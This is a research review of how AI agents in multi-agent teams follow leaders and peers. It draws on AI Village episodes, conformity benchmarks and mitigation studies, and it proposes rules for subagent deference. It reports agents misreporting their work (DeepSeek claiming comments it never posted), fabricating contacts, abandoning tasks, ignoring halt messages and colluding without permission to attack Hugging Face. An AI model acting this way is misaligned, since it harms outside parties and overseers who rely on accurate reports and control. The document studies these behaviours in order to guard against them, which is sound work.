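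To test whether agents act on the attitudes they report in the survey, an experimenter could put several live agents through the repeated rejections, let them talk to each other and have one propose that they all stop. Whether the agents delivered the next summary would then matter much more than their survey answers.

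## Observations of long-running and deployed agents

Experiments can show what agents do in situations a researcher has set up. Evidence of what they do over weeks of work, with events nobody planned, comes from deployed agents. The best-documented public example is the AI Village, where models from several companies share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity.

### How the Village works

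AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, has run the Village every weekday since April 2025. The Village started with four agents working two hours a day and later had 27 working eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Each has its own computer and internet access, and nearly all run on different models.

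Binksmith writes in *How the AI Village works* that the organisers usually set a new goal every Monday and send about one to four more messages during the week. Sometimes they let the agents wander off the goal to see what happens.

After every 40 actions, the software prompts an agent to write notes for later use. The agent reads these notes at the start of each new session, and they carry over from one goal to the next. A claim that one agent makes in the chat can therefore end up in another agent's notes and stay there for months.

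Claude models write the website's summaries of each goal, which carry a warning that they may contain inaccuracies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised both episodes below and took part in the first. The summaries are written to entertain and are probably more reliable on votes and dates than on why an agent did something.

### Who directs whom

The Village's website also profiles each agent, showing how often it asks other agents to do something, how often they agree and how often they follow through. The table uses AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader*, *Kimi K2.6* and *o1*.

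| Agent | Requests it made | Others agreed (%) | Others followed through (%) | Requests it received | It agreed (%) | It followed through (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Tuned Leader | 111 | 100 | 99 | 12 | 80 | 33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82 | 85 | 80 | 148 | 89 | 82 |
| o1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | – | – |

Some of these samples are tiny. o1 made one request and received one, so its profile gives no percentages. The leader's 33% represents at most four requests.

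The events behind the 99% figure began in May 2026, when the organisers asked five agents to train their own leader. According to AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, GPT-5.5 defined the leader as little more than a tool for handing out work. The agents trained a copy of Kimi K2.6 on 22 examples. The following week's goal was "Follow your leader!"

The leader proposed a dashboard of Village statistics and gave each teammate a part to build. They worked on it for 20 hours over five days and never voted the leader out, though they could have at any time. AI Village suggests that the leader's constant orders not to pause left them no time to reflect, and that the agents tended towards consensus anyway.

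The agents may have followed the leader simply because it was doing an acceptable job. The dashboard worked, and most of the leader's requests were for sensible code. The agents had few bad proposals to reject, so the 99% follow-through rate doesn't show whether they were deferring to the leader or cooperating as they ordinarily would.

The gap between the leader's 99% and Kimi's 80% is not clear evidence of a leader effect, because the humans had told the group to follow the leader and nobody had told it to follow Kimi. The two agents also made different requests, mostly at different times and to different colleagues. The 111 requests went to a handful of followers in less than a week, so they are closer to one observation than to 111 independent ones.

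Even this team didn't follow every order. Claude Opus 4.8 kept pausing despite the leader's repeated orders of "NO pausing", according to AI Digest. Gemini 3.5 Flash, by contrast, relied too much on orders. After finishing a task, it would search the chat history for new ones when it could have found something useful to do. A follow-through rate doesn't measure this drawback of having a leader, because an agent that waits for instructions can still carry out every one it gets.

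### An elected leader chooses the goal

In January 2026, the organisers told the agents to elect a leader, who would choose that week's goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* reports that GPT-5 drew up a timetable and planned an online ballot, but the form never appeared. Fifty minutes after the deadline, the agents gave up on the form and voted in the chat.

The Village's agents used approval voting, in which each voter can support several candidates. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received nine approvals. The Village had only about 11 agents at the time, so many must have approved all three. DeepSeek then won a runoff by seven votes to one and chose to make an interactive fiction game.

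The others started building the game straight away and kept at it for most of the week. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had just lost the election, packaged the game's files. Claude Opus 4.5 oversaw the testing of each fix, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote tools to check the result. The team needed four rounds of fixes because the early ones introduced new faults, but it published the game. On the Friday, DeepSeek won another vote 9–0, and its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, voted for it. DeepSeek chose a shared knowledge base as the next goal, and the team merged 40 entries that day.

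This is coordinated group action, the fourth rung of the ladder, and it lasted far longer than in most experiments. It is weaker evidence of deference to DeepSeek, because the organisers had said that the winner would choose the goal. An agent that ignored DeepSeek's choice would also have been ignoring the humans' assignment, whereas agents in the fishing simulation could ignore an elected leader's quota and still be playing the game.

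There is also no baseline for what the agents would have chosen without a leader. They might well have picked something similar, since Village agents had written an interactive story in 2025 and performed it in a park.

DeepSeek also didn't control everything. On the second day, a banner still had instructions to elect a leader, and some agents were unsure whether they had to vote again. GPT-5.1 settled this by ruling that DeepSeek's term lasted a week. According to a later AI Village post, the GPT agents had already acted separately during the election by setting up an infrastructure team for it. One of them may have led the others to do this, or they may have made the same choice because they came from the same developer.

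DeepSeek's election win is little evidence that it was a good choice. By August 2026, AI Village considered it the bossiest and most misaligned agent in the Village, with the highest detected rate of duping other agents. By then, other agents didn't always go along with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to help it push a made-up performance metric on Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to AI Digest, when DeepSeek reported that it had posted seven technical comments on other projects, Opus 4.8 checked and found none. But these incidents came months after the vote, and newer models had joined in the meantime, so they don't show that the original voters ignored warning signs.

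### The debates that gave way to bug reports

In the other episode, a group clearly dropped its task. In the first week of September 2025, seven agents had to form two teams and debate each other, with one agent as judge. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* gives this sequence:

- **Monday and Tuesday:** the agents debated topics such as a pause in AI development, but often missed their turns. They also kept writing preparation documents, and the organiser, Adam, advised them to do everything in the chat.
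- **Wednesday:** Adam reminded them of the goal. He added that nearly all the "bugs" they had reported in the past were their own misclicks or misunderstandings.
- **Thursday and Friday:** after ten debates in total, they stopped debating. They built bug trackers, tested supposed faults and wrote memos to the organisers.

On Friday, Claude Opus 4.1 reported that the agents could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had tested, and said this supported Adam's view. The other 52% were not necessarily real bugs, since an agent can easily make the same mistake twice.

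AI Digest's summary doesn't say which agent first suggested documenting bugs, or in what order the others joined in. It singles out Gemini 2.5 Pro as particularly determined. The model repeatedly tried to file a "State of the Platform" report and took each failure as further proof that the platform was broken.

The agents had this habit before the debates. AI Digest records that they spent most of the previous week documenting "platform bugs", though they were free to do whatever they liked. Gemini had suspected bugs even earlier. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how, during a contest to sell merchandise, Gemini saved notes about repeated errors to its memory and so came to expect that its next misclick would be a bug too. Its complaints also led other agents to doubt their own computers.

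Gemini is therefore the most likely source, but its influence probably built up over weeks rather than coming from a single proposal. The others also misclicked often, and some could have blamed the platform without Gemini's influence.

The episode counts as task abandonment, but the goal didn't specify a number of debates, so some agents may have thought ten were enough. Kozobarich finds that Village agents often can't tell when an open-ended task is finished, and that when one announces it is wrapping up for the day, others do the same.

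Another case that Kozobarich describes may help to explain why the reminders failed. The agents spent a day looking for a document that didn't exist, and when humans told them so, they took the correction as gaslighting. They treated their logs of the long search as evidence that there had been something to find. Something similar could have happened in the debate week. Adam's reminder was one message in the chat, while the supposed bugs were probably in the notes that agents read at the start of every session.

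The agents did take into account who was giving them instructions. When an outsider emailed them in Russian telling them to start debating, they checked with Adam and refused to act on the message. They were right that the outsider had no authority over them, although the outsider wanted the same thing as Adam.

The Village has a clearer example of one agent misleading the rest. While planning a live event in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Tekofsky reports that the belief that the list existed spread to every agent, and that the group lost more than eight hours as a result. The source of the error is known, and the other agents could not have independently invented the same list.

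### Peer influence in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing worked together, without permission, to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents may have joined in because others influenced them.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson highlights an agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. This is direct evidence that the agent had noticed its peers and used their behavior as a justification, but weaker evidence that their behavior changed its decision, since an agent can cite its peers to justify something it would have done anyway.

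Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had joined in the unauthorised communication and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents came and went over several days, and the vast majority of those active at the height of the attack were taking part, so these figures don't mean that 58% accepted a proposal and the rest rejected it.

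One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. The coordinator sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active, so other agents provided much of the direction. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

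Anderson warns that the strength of this influence is unclear. Agents were unlikely to see the others' messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been unusually willing to cheat. The group may have given them an excuse to do so more than a new goal. This selection could also explain why Anderson knows of no agent that tried to report or stop the group, although AI Village notes that some refused to take part.

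OpenAI's technical report contains evidence that suggests the participants were not typical. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation (22%), but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed. Agents with a hopeless task had more reason to look for help and less to lose by abandoning the intended approach. OpenAI still counts messages from peers as one of the causes, along with the impossible tasks and how long agents kept working. An agent could easily have been looking for a way to cheat already and then gone further because of what the others told it.

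Anderson reports that OpenAI attributes much of the deference between agents to subagent training, in which a model learns to work under an orchestrator. This is plausible because a subagent does well in training by accepting tasks from another agent. If the model learns to do what any agent asks, rather than only what its orchestrator asks, it may treat a message from an unfamiliar agent as an assignment.

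OpenAI's report offers a similar explanation for the unauthorised communication. OpenAI's models learn to collaborate through an official tool, and the company believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels. However, evidence that models talk to their peers doesn't show that they obey them.

Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, but Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, so comparing companies doesn't show whether subagent training is responsible. A developer could test this more directly by giving the same proposals to versions of one model from before and after subagent training, with some proposals coming from an orchestrator and some from an unrelated peer. If the training is responsible, the later version should be more willing to drop its own task for the unrelated peer.

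### What a long record adds

Few experiments would have revealed how Gemini's misclicks led to a belief that shaped its work months later, because an agent in a typical conformity test has no past beyond its prompt. The Village also mixes models from many developers, so when most of its agents make the same choice, they can't simply be copies of one model. Many deployed teams may be closer to this mix than to the uniform groups in most experiments.

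On the last day of the "Follow your leader!" week, the leader ran out of credits and was offline for about an hour. The team carried on without it and merged several more changes. This wasn't a controlled test, since the followers still had work from earlier rounds, but it suggests that they didn't need constant orders.

The main weakness is that there is only one Village. Nobody can rerun the debate week without Gemini, or the January election with a different winner. Each model normally has one instance with one set of memories, so a fresh copy might behave quite differently. Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment". It can show that a group of agents sometimes drops its task against a human's wishes, but not how often this happens or how much of it one agent caused.

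Choosing examples after the fact makes this worse. AI Village argues that observations in the Village could have predicted many features of the Hugging Face incident, but acknowledges that it picked examples that fit. The two settings also differ in many ways. The Village has 27 agents on 27 models, working in the open with a human helpdesk, while OpenAI ran about 1,200 instances of two models that had no instructions for contacting the researchers and no way to do so. The Village's agents have not turned to desperate measures when given impossible goals, such as reducing global poverty. Its organisers suspect this is because nobody rewards them for succeeding.

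AI Digest has made over a year of transcripts available to researchers, who could use them to find out who first proposed the bug reports and who joined next. Knowing this wouldn't give them a baseline, though.

The organisers came closest to measuring how much agents follow each other when they repeated a contest to complete as many games as possible, this time without sharing information in the chat. In the original contest, agents had announced in the chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. In the repeat, Tekofsky reports, agents stuck with whichever game they found first. The agents that copied others in the original contest scored higher than they would have alone.

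## Tests of ways to reduce harmful following

A good remedy makes agents follow bad proposals less often without making them ignore good ones. Many tests measure only how often agents follow bad proposals, so a method can look successful when it has just made agents less likely to follow proposals of either kind.

Researchers have mostly tested prompts and training by placing a single model among scripted peers. Measures for whole teams, such as deciding who may end a task, are largely proposals extrapolated from the experiments.

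### Prompts for independence

Weng and colleagues tried two prompts on BenchForm. One gave the model the persona of a thoughtful, independent thinker. The other, called reflection, asked the model to re-evaluate its answer.

The persona and reflection both usually reduced harmful following. In the Trust protocol, where peers with a good record give a wrong answer, GPT-4o lost 37.9% of its right answers without a remedy, 23.8% with the persona and 11.0% with reflection. But reflection raised Qwen2 72B's losses from 30.5% to 45.0%, because the model tended to drop its own answer for the majority's when it reconsidered.

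Weng and colleagues report how these prompts affected conformity, but not how they affected overall accuracy. When its peers were right, Llama 3.1 405B fixed 29.0% of its errors without the persona prompt but only 13.2% with it, even though the prompt told models to stay open to correct answers. This model gets about 26% of the questions wrong when it answers alone, so the persona would lower its accuracy by roughly 4 points whenever its peers are right.

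*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* measured both effects on 23 open models. The table shows changes in percentage points for five of the paper's six methods on MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. "Kept" is the share of right answers that models kept when all their peers were wrong, and "fixed" is the share of errors they fixed when all their peers were right.

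| Method | MMLU: kept | MMLU: fixed | GPQA: kept | GPQA: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate (one peer gives a different wrong answer) | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Independent persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Instruction to decide on the merits | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reasoning before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

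The instruction to decide on the merits was designed to improve both figures, but it didn't. Without other evidence, a model can't tell whether a confident peer is right or wrong, so a prompt that makes it doubt confident peers who are wrong also makes it doubt those who are right.

Whether reflection helps overall depends on how often the peers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 75% of MMLU questions right alone, and its peers always agree with each other and are equally likely to be wrong whether or not the model is. Reflection then raises accuracy by 0.75 × 7.9 = 5.9 points when the peers are wrong and lowers it by 0.25 × 15.3 = 3.8 points when they are right. It therefore improves average accuracy only if the peers are wrong more than about 39% of the time. Competent peers should be wrong much less often than that, though a developer who expects hostile messages may still want to use reflection.

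Qu and colleagues found the same trade-off in smaller models. Reflection cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 41.2% when all peers were wrong, but it cut beneficial revision from 52.7% to 33.4% when all peers were right. It mostly made models return to their first answer, whether or not it was correct.

Step-by-step reasoning is more promising. It halved average conformity in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, from 13.3% to 6.7%. In the 23-model study, it helped models keep 7.2 points more of their right answers and fix 9.6 points more of their errors on the 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics. It made little difference on subjects that depend on recall. Reasoning probably helps by giving the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers, which it can't do if the model only remembers or guesses.

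Developers could also limit the drawbacks of a sceptical prompt by using it selectively. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) uses a prediction model to rank cases by their risk of harmful conformity. In the riskiest cases, the agent gets an extra instruction to change its answer only for reasons it can find itself. How much this helps should depend on how well the prediction model can distinguish harmful changes from useful ones.

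### Training

Song and colleagues used KAIROS to compare prompting with two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on questions paired with the right answers. Reinforcement learning lets it attempt questions and rewards good results. With peers present, average accuracy was 44.2% after fine-tuning, 48.2% with a reflection prompt, 52.4% with an independent persona and 60.7% after the best version of reinforcement learning. That version showed the model its peers' answers during training and rewarded only a correct final answer.

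Fine-tuning seems to have taught models to copy their peers. When peers offered the right answer, a small Llama model fixed 94.5% of its errors after fine-tuning, up from 44.1%. But when peers pushed a plausible wrong answer, fine-tuned models sometimes did worse than models without fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning made models more accurate but not clearly more independent. The best version scored 65.6% alone and still lost about 7% of that accuracy when it had peers. Song and colleagues write in their abstract that reinforcement learning made models less robust to social influence than the untrained versions, but in their results they call the robustness comparable. Compared with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 16.4% with peers and by 12.3% without them, so much of the gain probably didn't come from handling peers better. People who use a model through a provider's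 service also often can't train it.

### Why more scepticism is not enough

Two of Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 suggest that telling every agent to be more sceptical would solve one problem by making another worse, even if a developer were willing to lose some good advice.

In the experiment where one of four scouts lied, more doubt would have helped the Sonnet models, provided they doubted the lying scout. One simple policy that Anthropic used for comparison did this by ignoring a scout once its reports had contradicted those of two others.

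In the hidden-profile tasks, groups instead do better when they trust a lone colleague who holds a decisive fact. Groups of every model except Mythos 5 already chose wrongly in most episodes, and more doubt about lone colleagues would have led them to choose wrongly even more often.

Telling agents to ignore any report that no other agent confirms would block many of the liar's reports, but it would also discard the decisive facts in the hidden-profile tasks, because nobody else can confirm them. A better rule would be to trust a source less when others contradict it, and to investigate a claim that only one agent could make. Anthropic compares this to how courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

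These experiments compared models and didn't test remedies. Still, Mythos 5 did well on both tasks, so a model can listen to a lone colleague without being gullible.

### Why five agreeing agents are not five independent checks

People often add agents as reviewers because they expect agreement among several of them to be strong evidence. Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328 and all five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. So when all five agree, they are about 1,000 times as likely to be right as wrong.

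Now suppose that on half the questions the five agents act as one, either because they share a model or because four of them copy the first:

P(all right) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.328 = 0.564

P(all wrong) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.00032 = 0.100

The odds drop to 5.6 to 1. A single agent gives odds of 4 to 1, so the other four raise our confidence only from 80% to 85%. Even if the agents act as a single agent on just a tenth of the questions, the odds are only about 18 to 1.

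Agents can also lose their independence by talking to each other. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents running on small open models spend ten rounds discussing contested questions such as immigration levels. The agents started with opinions spread evenly across both sides. In a matched control run, the same agents saw only their own earlier replies.

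The variance in the agents' opinions fell by 44% even when they were alone, and by 70% to 86% on average in groups, depending on who could read whom. In 53 of 108 discussions, all the agents that still took a side ended on the same side. These questions have no right answer, so the agents weren't converging on a correct one.

### Private first answers

The simplest way to preserve some independence is to collect each agent's answer before it reads anyone else's. An orchestrator can then count these answers or look for disagreements among them, whatever happens in the later discussion.

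Having an agent answer before it sees its peers' answers doesn't reliably stop it from switching to a wrong one. In Qu and colleagues' study, models changed most of their right answers when their peers unanimously gave a wrong one, even though the models could still see their first answers. Developers should therefore store first answers where agents can't change them during the discussion.

Fadel and colleagues tested a more elaborate version, in which each agent wrote private replies as well as a public one, and software told it how much to rely on its own view. This usually took three replies per round instead of one, plus a judge model. The groups' public replies took an average of 3.9 rounds to lose half their variance, compared with 2.8 without the remedy, but their private replies converged as fast as before.

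Having each agent start with a sentence about its own role, such as nurse or accountant, delayed the loss by 0.8 rounds and added almost no tokens, far fewer than the other remedy. Neither remedy prevented the loss, and about two-thirds of it happened by the second round, so agents should vote independently before any discussion.

A private first answer adds little work when the question is short, but on a long task it could mean that every agent does the whole job, so a short independent plan may be better. A vote on first answers also fails on hidden-profile tasks, because the agents haven't yet shared the facts they need.

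### Room for dissent

Discussion can fix that problem only if agents speak up when they disagree. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a small correct minority can win over a wrong majority. In their model, the minority grows only if agents hide their disagreement less often than a critical rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here γ is the net rate at which agents that see dissent move to the right answer, and a is how often an agent that publicly sides with the majority also adopts its answer in private. With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, c* is 0.55, so the minority grows if dissenters go along with the majority less than 55% of the time. If a rises to 0.9, c* falls to 0.40.

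Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models on hidden-profile tasks. Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide their disagreement less and increased the benefit of discussion. Telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect. An honesty instruction takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth trying, although the reasoning models stayed above their critical rate even when given one. The researchers also forced four models to always state their private answer. Only GPT-4o mini benefited, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

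Turning reasoning off also increased the benefit of discussion, which seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning helps models resist wrong peers. The results probably differ because a model can work out a maths answer alone, but in a hidden-profile task it needs facts that other agents hold. The reasoning models tended to share facts that supported their own answer and withhold those that supported the correct one. They also adopted the majority's answer in private more often. Developers could therefore have agents reason alone first when one agent can solve the problem, and share all their relevant facts before recommending anything when the information is spread out. These experiments did not test the second suggestion.

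A stronger measure would be a protected route for dissent, which would let an agent send an objection straight to the user or an independent reviewer without the lead being able to block or edit it. This would help in teams like Shen and colleagues' consultancy, where agents stopped writing to colleagues who objected. The proposal is untested, though warnings from honest agents did reduce cheating in Vaid's experiments.

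An objection's content probably matters more than having an official dissenter. In the 23-model study, a dissenter with the right answer helped, but a devil's advocate that just gave another wrong answer barely did. Agents should therefore have to include evidence with their objections. The main drawback is the time reviewers spend on false alarms. A dishonest agent could also misuse the route for objections, so it shouldn't give anyone the power to stop or reverse a colleague's work.

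### Mixed models and outside evidence

Using different models should make correlated choices less common, but it won't eliminate them. Fadel and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which models gave the same wrong answer far more often than chance, especially the more accurate models. Different models also influence each other when they communicate. In Minegishi and colleagues' naming games, groups tended to adopt the strongest model's label.

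A mix of models is therefore likely to be most useful for private first answers. Before paying for a second model, a developer can check on past tasks how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. A second model also means more software to maintain, and a much weaker one may add more errors than it catches.

Qu and colleagues recommend treating peers' answers as claims to check instead of votes to count. The 23-model study predicts that searching for information or using a tool would help a model resist wrong peers and still learn from right ones. Neither study tested whether such checks help, but it seems plausible that they would, because a file or a test result doesn't depend on what the other agents think.

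However, a check can mislead agents if its evidence is wrong. The test that Vaid's agents could run, for example, was wrong. Checks also take tool calls and time, and a team that repeats all of its members' work gains little from dividing it. It therefore makes sense to check the claims that would change the plan or lead to an action that is hard to undo.

### When agents should defer

A subagent shouldn't debate every instruction from its orchestrator, because the orchestrator can often see how the parts of a job fit together, and teams work much more slowly when subagents refuse reasonable assignments. In Paliskara and colleagues' release-planning experiment, teams did better when the lead told one agent to stop.

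An orchestrator's authority should cover how to divide the work, but not what is true or what the user wants. These would be reasonable defaults for a subagent:

| What the message asks for | From the orchestrator | From another subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Take on or drop part of the work | Do it | Treat it as a suggestion and check with the orchestrator |
| Accept a factual claim | Check it if much depends on it | Check it if much depends on it |
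| Break a rule or exceed the user's permissions | Refuse and report it | Refuse and report it |
| Change or end the whole task | Pause and ask the user | Keep working, and ask the user if the reason is good |

The last row follows from a rule that only the user or a named human may change or end the task. In Anthropic's migration experiment, some agents gave up their users' goals to settle a conflict. Such a rule would have left the choice of programming language to the users. The experiments described so far didn't test this rule.

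Agents must still be free to pause at any time, or the rule could lead them to continue harmful or impossible work. The software should enforce the rule where it can, for example by listing a task as unfinished until a human closes it. Instructions alone may not be enough, since the agents in Munirathinam's test ignored most of the messages telling them to halt.

Waiting for the named human to reply can cause delays. If a team discovers at midnight that its task is impossible and the human replies at nine in the morning, the team loses nine hours. Naming a deputy or letting the user set conditions for stopping in advance, such as a spending limit, would help.

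### Measuring the leader effect before launch

A deployer can measure the leader effect on its own team with a fairly simple test:

1. Choose realistic tasks and write several proposals for each. Some should be good, some should be bad in ways that followers could detect, and at least one should be to stop early.
2. Run matched teams in which the leader makes the proposal, an ordinary peer makes it or nobody does.
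3. Record what the followers do as well as what they say, and count each team as one observation.
4. Subtract the baseline from the adoption rate.

In an invented example, 18 of 30 teams skip a required check when the leader proposes skipping it, compared with 3 of 30 when nobody does. The leader effect is 50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29 to 71. If 15 of 30 teams also skip the check when an ordinary peer proposes it, most of the influence comes from the proposal rather than the leader's position, so taking away the leader's title would do little to reduce skipping.

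Testing a remedy on both good and bad proposals shows whether it has made the team more discerning. If adoption of both falls by the same amount, the remedy has only made the team less likely to follow proposals in general.

Two methods from the research could make the test more informative. Fadel and colleagues started each group and its control from the same first round, which removes some of the chance variation between them. Mansuri and colleagues asked agents for a private answer as well as a public one after each round. A large gap between the two suggests that agents are hiding their disagreement, although the private answer is also an output and may not reveal what the model actually believes.

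Testing each proposal takes 90 runs, with 30 teams in each of three conditions. If the task is expensive to run, a deployer could use a shortened version of it and test only the proposals that would do the most damage if followers accepted them. The test is worth repeating whenever the team switches to a new model, because models differ a lot in how readily they follow.
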